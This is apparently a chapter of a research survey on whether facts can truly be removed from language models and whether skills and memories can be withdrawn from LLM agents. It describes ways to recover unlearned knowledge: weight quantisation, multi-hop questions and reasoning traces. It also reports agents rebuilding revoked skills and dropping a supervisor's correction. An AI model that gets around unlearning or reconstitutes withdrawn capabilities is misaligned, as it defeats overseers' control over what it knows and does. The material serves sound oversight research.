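In Eval-DU, the researchers know every fact and every rule. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary knowledge in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, where no such list exists for a language model. For each of 200 target facts per model, they used YAGO3-10, a public database of more than a million facts, to choose related facts up to three steps away. They asked the unlearned model about these facts and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. A second language model then rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly the remaining facts supported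 the target.

The unlearning score is the proportion by which this rating fell after unlearning. In most settings it was at least 20% lower than a score based only on the target, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. One model appeared to have forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The second model could infer the target from these two facts.

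Those facts make the target likely but don't prove it. Wei and colleagues count such clues because much real knowledge has this form. A person who attends a company's board meetings and signs its executive decisions is probably its chief executive, though no strict rule implies it. A test that used only strict rules would miss the connection. However, the result depends on the second model's judgement. Wei and colleagues compared its ratings with those of PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. But people sometimes missed inferences in large sets of facts, and the model sometimes missed inferences that took several steps.

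Preserving related knowledge also preserved facts from which the removed fact could be inferred. Among the settings that left at least 80% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged, the best unlearning score was 0.585, where 1 means complete unlearning.

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, put indirect questions to the unlearned model. A direct question might ask who wrote *The Shining*, and a two-step question might ask who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. Averaged over 12 unlearning methods, an 8-billion-weight Llama model answered 20.1% of direct questions correctly, 27.0% of two-step questions and 33.9% of three-step questions. Before unlearning, the order was reversed, with 98.6% correct on direct questions and 84.1% on three-step questions.

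To answer the two-step question, the model still needs the fact that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, which it was supposed to lose. So although its answer looks like deduction, the fact may have been suppressed rather than removed. Shah and colleagues found that the model usually identifies the answer to a direct question in its middle layers, but in a two-step question it identifies the book in the early layers and the author later. They suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the route for direct questions. If so, the item is still in the model in many of these failures, unlike in the Brookfield example, where someone can infer a missing item from others.

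Qian and colleagues tested whether the logical form of a question matters. They wrote 500 questions in each of six forms from a set of general facts, and further questions from the Harry Potter books. One question asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. They tested six unlearning methods on three models and measured

```
forget quality = 1 − accuracy after / accuracy before
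```

The table gives forget quality, in percent, for three of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Attention shifting trains the model to attend less to important words in the forget set. A negative number means the model got better at those questions after unlearning.

| Form of question | Gradient ascent | Task vector | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.0 | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain: A gives B, and B gives C | 82.8 | 63.5 | −16.3 |
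| General rule applied to one case | 76.7 | 52.7 | −54.8 |
| If A then B; not B, so not A | 88.6 | 27.6 | −43.9 |
| A or B; not A, so B | 33.3 | 34.9 | 71.0 |
| Same thing under another name | 69.1 | 39.8 | 61.5 |
| What two things have in common | 74.7 | 69.4 | 72.5 |

Gradient ascent appeared to work fairly well when tested with direct questions and chains, but the model kept two thirds of its original accuracy on questions answered by elimination. Some of that accuracy may come from guessing, which is easier when some of the possible answers can be ruled out. Elimination questions were among the hardest for gradient ascent but among the easiest for attention shifting, so no single form of question works as a test for every method.

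Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the unlearned knowledge without giving the models new information. Storing the weights less precisely recovered 85.7% of the direct answers that gradient ascent had removed from the Llama model, and 88.5% of the indirect ones. Hu and colleagues had recovered little this way, so the attack's success depends on the model and the unlearning method. None of the six unlearning methods combined strong forgetting, resistance to recovery and good general reasoning.

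Models that write out their reasoning before answering can still reveal, in that reasoning, knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that after RMU a model no longer gave the right final answer to a multiple-choice question, but its written reasoning still pointed to the right option. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines the goal for such models as removing the material's influence from both the reasoning and the answer. The written reasoning also helps an overseer, because it can show a deduction that the final answer does not.

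### Searching for the supporting facts

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to find the supporting facts and remove as few of them as possible. Their method, DUMIC, works in three stages:

1. **Search.** Starting from the subject of the target fact, DUMIC asks the model for related facts and follows them towards the object. It also uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to read names from the model's internal layers that the model did not mention in its answer.
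2. **Select.** A language model checks whether the facts on each path really support the target. DUMIC then drops facts that the original model doesn't hold with enough confidence.
3. **Sever.** DUMIC chooses the set of facts that breaks every remaining path at the lowest total cost, where the cost of losing a fact is the model's confidence in it.

Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, and the model has these confidences, which are invented:

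| | About Ron | About Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur is the father | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Molly is the mother | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Each row is a path to the target and needs both of its facts. The penalty is 1.55 for removing the two facts about Ginny and 1.90 for removing the two about Ron, so DUMIC removes the facts about Ginny, and the model forgets who her parents are. The penalty is based on the model's confidence in a fact as a measure of its value, but people may need a fact that the model holds weakly.

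Wang and colleagues tested the method on the 100 facts from the Harry Potter books with the most supporting paths. They applied five unlearning methods to two models with about 30 billion weights. Their effectiveness score measures how far unlearning broke or weakened the supporting paths, and a second score gives the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same. The table shows the results for NPO.

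| Facts to unlearn | Qwen: paths | Qwen: nearby facts | Gemma: paths | Gemma: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.568 | 0.897 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.965 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.900 |

Gemma's perfect score in the second row is worthless, because the model's reasoning score fell to zero. DUMIC avoided that collapse by selecting far fewer facts. On Qwen, it unlearned 236 facts in total, compared with 616 when Wang and colleagues included all the supporting facts.

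Some of DUMIC's advantage came from having more training examples. When Wang and colleagues gave target-only unlearning the same number of examples, 236, its score with NPO on Qwen rose from 0.794 to 0.893, close to DUMIC's 0.926, and it preserved more of the nearby facts. That was the smallest gap among the five methods. The largest was for NPO with a retain term, where DUMIC scored 0.883 to target-only unlearning's 0.716 and lost only slightly more nearby knowledge. Selecting the supporting facts helps, but less than it appeared to in the first comparison.

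The search is quick, averaging 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 on Gemma, but it is incomplete. It found usable paths for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma. On Gemma it kept 1,376 paths, whereas a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794. The average effectiveness score on Qwen also fell as the number of targets grew, from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search covered the additional targets less well.

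### Rules and networks point by point

Deleting a rule raises the same logical problem as unlearning a fact, but the two methods differ in what they let a supervisor find out and control.

| | Deleting a rule | Unlearning in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing the item | The supervisor gives its name | The developer collects examples that involve it |
| Certainty that the item is gone | Complete for that rule, though others may duplicate it | Tests can expose what remains but can't prove that nothing does |
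| Knowing what depends on it | Dependency records can show this, if someone kept them | Researchers have to infer it from the model's answers and activations |
| Re-derivation | Possible if the remaining rules imply the conclusion | Possible from strict implications, weaker clues or a definition in the prompt |
| Side effects | Other rules keep their text, but behaviour may change | Related facts and general reasoning may suffer |
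| Reversing it | Load the rule's text again | Restore a saved copy, losing any later training |
| Cost | Deletion is immediate; finding derivations and testing take longer | Every removal needs training as well as searching and testing |

Removing a rule gives more certainty that the item is gone than erasing it from a network does, even when the network is small and its knowledge is logical. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes erasing one logical clause from a network whose workings researchers could inspect. Some knowledge of the clause remained and could re-emerge when the network was trained on unrelated clauses. One proposed explanation is that clauses share features, so training on some can partly rebuild another. Another is that the erasure changed the weights so little that almost any further training could undo it. By contrast,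 reloading L3 into the robot would not bring back L1.

The two differ most in how well a supervisor can know what supports a conclusion. A program can list every minimal way of deriving deliver-through(d) from the robot's rules, so the supervisor can confirm that a proposed deletion breaks them all. A large system may have too many derivations to list, but all of its rules can still be searched. DUMIC, however, has to find a model's facts by querying the model, and when it finds no more paths, nobody can tell whether any remain. Wang and colleagues could estimate what they had missed only because they had built a separate reference graph.

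That advantage is limited to what the system itself can derive. Neither kind of deletion stops people from working out a secret by combining the system's remaining answers with what they already know.

Undoing one of several removals is also simpler with rules. If a supervisor deletes L1 in March and L3 in April, they can restore L1 in May and leave L3 out. With a network, restoring the copy from before March would undo both removals. A developer could put each removal in its own detachable adapter, as BLADE does for a single removal, but the knowledge would then remain in the network's underlying weights.

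Networks, however, hold a great deal of knowledge that nobody has managed to write as rules. Writing down even the simplest part takes work. To build their reference graph, Wang and colleagues used two large language models to extract 1,862 entities and 4,122 relations from the seven Harry Potter books. Such a graph can record that Arthur is Ron's father, but it doesn't contain what a model needs to write a convincing conversation between them. Even YAGO3-10, with more than a million facts, has only 37 types of relation.

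Much of this knowledge consists of weak clues like those about the chief executive. Someone could try to write them as rules with certainty factors, but these would be as hard to delete cleanly as MYCIN's. Rules are easiest to delete cleanly when they hold without exception, but a hospital robot also has to judge whether a person in the corridor is about to step into its path.

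## Can single learned skills be withdrawn from language-model agents?

Some AI agents use a language model for reasoning and save what they learn as notes, procedures or code outside the model's weights. For each task, the agent retrieves the items that look relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. Each item is stored separately, so a person can delete one as easily as a Soar rule.

*Voyager* (2023) describes an early example, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It saved its skills as executable code, combined them into more complex ones, and reused them to solve new tasks in a new world. By 2026, a "skill" usually meant a short document, often written by an expert, that an agent loads when a task requires it.

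These documents are less predictable than rules because a neural network has to interpret them. L3 rejects a ward door whenever its conditions match, but a note telling the robot to stay out of wards at night works only if the agent retrieves it and the model follows it. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tagged parts of expert-written skills and added a request to follow the tagged parts as written. With no other changes to the skills, the average success rate of six agents rose by 4.8 percentage points on SkillsBench, a set of tasks that come with such skills.

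### How agents discard skills

Some agents forget skills through disuse, as Soar can. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an agent that deletes a skill after five consecutive rounds without selecting it. A prohibition like L3 could easily go five rounds without applying. The agent can also promote a skill to a standing rule, which appears in every later prompt and is exempt from this deletion. But it consults usage statistics when choosing what to promote, so it might pass over a prohibition that seldom comes up.

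Other systems test skills by removing them. *SkillBrew* (2026) reruns the same episode without one skill, then has a language model compare the two runs and decide whether to keep, rewrite or remove the skill. This is the same trial the technician ran in the delivery robot example, except that removal is irreversible. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes a library that prunes components that often fail or go unused, then repairs or discards the skills that depended on them. Soar's excise command removes a rule without repairing or discarding the rules that depended on it.

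### Skills the model can do without

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, looked for skills that a model no longer needed. For each skill, another language model wrote a task that called for the skill's content, and the model under test tried the task three times without the skill. Wang and colleagues treated the skill as unnecessary for that model if the model met at least 80% of the requirements that depended on the skill's content, and if some other model did better with the skill than without it. They added the second condition because a high score might only mean that the task was easy. Nearly half of the high scores failed this check.

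After 18 unnecessary skills were deleted from SkillsBench, the agent's average score on its tasks rose by 0.2 points, which is well within the margin of error. Deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points.

The 18 deletions are encouraging for someone who wants a smaller library but not for a supervisor who wants to stop a behaviour, because the model, like the robot without L1, could do the same work without the stored item. Some losses could still be hidden in the average, because only 17 of the 81 tasks used the deleted skills, and a drop of about 11 points on those tasks would be within the margin of error.

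Some skills are necessary for one model but not for another. Across four models, 37% of the skills were necessary for at least one and unnecessary for at least one other. Deleting a skill may therefore stop a behaviour today but fail to stop it after the developer installs a new model, even though nobody has restored the skill.

A trial that shows no change is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation of 49 software-engineering skills in which 39 made no difference to the pass rate. The agent passed every test with or without the skill in 24 of those cases, and had the same pass rate, below 100%, both times in the other 15. A supervisor therefore needs to check what the agent can do without the skill as well as how much the skill adds.

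Guo and colleagues' method could help predict whether deleting a skill document will change a model's behavior. They asked each model to write ten skills from a one-sentence topic, without showing it the expert's version. Then they counted how many of the ten contained each instruction in the expert's document. If an instruction appears in all ten, the model will probably still follow it after a supervisor deletes the document. Deletion is more likely to change the model's behavior when the instruction appears in none.

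The same count predicted which instructions the models would drop when they rewrote the expert skills. Guo and colleagues had each model revise these skills 30 times, without feedback on whether the changes helped. On average, 84% of the instructions found in all ten of the model's own versions survived, compared with 23% of those found in none. Success on SkillsBench fell from 40.2% to 25.7%. Restoring only the lost instructions that the model had never written itself raised it to 34.5%, while restoring only the other lost instructions raised it to 30.1%.

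An agent that maintains its own notes can lose a supervisor's correction without anyone deleting it. For example, a ban on entering one hospital's wards at night could be among the first instructions lost, because a model would be unlikely to supply that local knowledge on its own.

### Copies that a deletion misses

Agents often summarise their memories, and a summary can repeat what a supervisor has deleted. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented secret code, stored a summary of its records, and deleted the record that contained the code. When they asked for the code once, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model gave it in 68% of cases. Matched agents that had not received the code never gave it. The result shows that deleted information can survive in a summary, but not how often this happens in practice, because the summary in this test copied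 the records word for word.

In another test, no complete copy of the code remained, but its three parts were in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, none could give the full code, though they still revealed the other parts. Similarly, removing one member of a kernel is enough to break a derivation.

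A faulty test can hide such leaks. In one comparison, two models officially scored zero even though about three quarters of their replies contained the secret. The scoring program had checked a different field from the one specified in the prompt.

Saleh and colleagues stopped the leaks by deleting every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilding it from the remaining records. This worked because their system had recorded every derivation. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in Zep Agent Skills. When a person deletes a source record, every skill that cites it immediately becomes unavailable, and the system schedules a repair. A survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), warns that without such follow-up a skill can remain after the record it came from is deleted.

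Copies can also exist in an agent's current work. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting a stored record changed nothing while the target remained in the agent's summary, plan and cache. Its system could use records of what depended on the target to rebuild only the affected parts. This removed the leaks as completely as a full reset while recomputing 133 tokens instead of 1,235. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that agents could rebuild a revoked skill from traces in files, transcripts and memory.

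Asking an agent to forget is no substitute for access to its storage. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) reports that the request changed nothing in most memory systems, and that one simple system stored the request as another piece of conversation.

Deleting a faulty memory also leaves in place the conclusions the agent has already drawn from it. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 150 cases in which a bad memory had led to a wrong answer. Their program traced what depended on the memory, kept anything with independent support, and redid the other steps that affected the answer. It corrected 85.3% of the answers, compared with 34% when they only deleted the memories the agent had retrieved.

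However, the error returned in 26.6% of the corrected cases when the agent faced the same request again. Redoing about three quarters of the recorded steps reduced this to 7.1%, but took about four times as many calls to the model. The program's test for independent support is also lenient. If a plan sets both a destination and a budget, the program keeps the whole plan as long as one sound source supports the destination.

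### Agentic Unlearning step by step

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, try to remove information from an agent's memory and its weights together to prevent "backflow", in which information removed from one returns from the other. The model might regenerate a deleted memory and save it again, or retrieve a stored copy of something that training had removed from its weights. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) offers evidence of the second kind in five of six unlearned models, which scored higher on the material they were supposed to have forgotten when they had access to memory.

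The system keeps raw memories, such as records of conversations, and the summaries, reflections and knowledge-graph entries built from them. A knowledge graph stores things and the relations between them. A separate dependency graph links each raw memory to the items derived from it, and each of these items has a reference count, in effect the number of sources it has left.

Suppose a hospital agent has two memories. In M1, a nurse says that blood samples go by the east lift. In M2, a porter says that the east lift is closed on Sundays. A supervisor wants to remove M1.

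| Item | Sources | Sources left without M1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: "Blood samples go by the east lift" | M1 | 0 | Deleted |
| Knowledge-graph entry for the east lift | M1, M2 | 1 | Kept |
| Summary: "The east lift takes blood samples and is closed on Sundays" | M1, M2 | 1 | Kept |

The removal works like this:

1. The system adds M1 to a blocklist, so that retrieval skips it immediately.
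2. It follows the dependency graph from M1 to everything derived from it.
3. It marks affected reflections as outdated and lowers the reference counts of shared items.
4. It deletes items whose count has reached zero.
5. It deletes M1 and the entry that lets the agent find it by searching.
6. It trains the model to stop giving the information.

Reference counting keeps the knowledge-graph entry, which the agent still needs for M2. But it also keeps the second summary, which still contains the nurse's instruction. Wang and colleagues report that their system updates summaries after a deletion. That update is essential here because the count doesn't show which words came from M1. Also, if a summary and a reflection each count the other as a source, neither count reaches zero, a problem that truth maintenance avoids.

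The paper's deletion formula also conflicts with this procedure. The formula removes everything reachable from M1 in the dependency graph, which would delete all three items. That would be more thorough, but the agent would lose its entry for the east lift.

In step 6, training minimises

```
loss = error on retained material
       + λ × T² × KL(model, random model)
```

KL measures how far the model's predictions on the forget set are from those of a network with random weights. Lowering it makes the model less certain about that material. λ sets the weight of this term, and T is a temperature that smooths both sets of predictions. Cleaning the memory before training keeps the training from putting the deleted information back.

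Wang and colleagues tested the method on a medical model with about eight billion weights and a memory of 2,000 entries. The table shows the results of removing 100 MedQA medical exam questions. The last column shows how well someone could tell whether the agent had learned from a given question, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on unseen questions | Detecting learned questions |
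|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory removal only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weight update only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

In a separate demonstration, a deletion request reduced retrieval of the target memories from 100% to zero. With only the memories removed, the agent still answered 85.7% of the MedQA questions correctly, because the model itself contained enough medical knowledge. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes between no longer retrieving an item and no longer being able to answer.

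The fall to 73% is weaker evidence of removal than it looks. The original agent did about as well on unseen questions as on the forget set, so an agent that had never seen the forgotten questions would probably have answered around 90% of them correctly. The weight update seems to have pushed the agent below that level, much as BLADE did with its invented authors. The last column is better evidence, since the combined method made the learned questions harder to detect than either part did alone. Testing whether the weights still held the information would require retraining, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment.

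Memory mattered more on MedMCQA, another set of exam questions. Deleting only the target entries left accuracy on the forget set at 88.3%, while rebuilding the memory from retained material lowered it to 72.0%, close to the full method's 71.3%. Both experiments removed exam questions, so they are only indirect evidence about withdrawing a procedure.

### Skills absorbed by training

If an agent's weights never change, its model can't absorb a skill, so deleting every copy of the skill leaves only what the model already knew. But some developers train the model while it uses a skill library. In *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt each task several times and randomly withheld skills from some attempts. They tracked the model's mastery of a skill (its success rate without the skill) and the skill's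 utility (the success rate with the skill minus the rate without it).

For one skill, estimated mastery rose from a neutral starting value of 0.5 to 0.97, while utility stayed at zero. The program then retired the skill. After training, the agent completed 78.1% of simulated household tasks with its library and 72.7% without it. The same model trained without a library completed 58.6%. Most of the library's benefit remained after the agent lost access to every skill. This is good evidence that a model can absorb what a library provides during training, though it may also master any one skill through practice alone.

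Other developers deliberately train the model to absorb skills into its weights. *SKILL0* (2026) withdraws skills during training until the agent works without any. *SIRI* (2026) trains a model to repeat, without skills, the successful actions it took with them, then discards the skill library. A supervisor who receives such an agent has no stored skill to delete and has to use weight-based unlearning instead.

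Absorption could also happen by accident. A company might withdraw a skill and then train its next model on transcripts in which the old agent used that skill. These experiments make that plausible but do not show it, because their developers chose training methods that would transfer the skills.

An agent that keeps learning may also write a deleted skill again. Unlike Soar, Zhu and colleagues' program rejects any new skill that closely resembles one it removed as harmful, but it lets retired skills return if the model starts to fail without them. The program also had to filter out repeated proposals for skills already in the library, which suggests that the agent's failures often led to the same lesson. A supervisor who deletes a skill without blocking its return should therefore watch for new versions, including reworded ones that a similarity check might miss.
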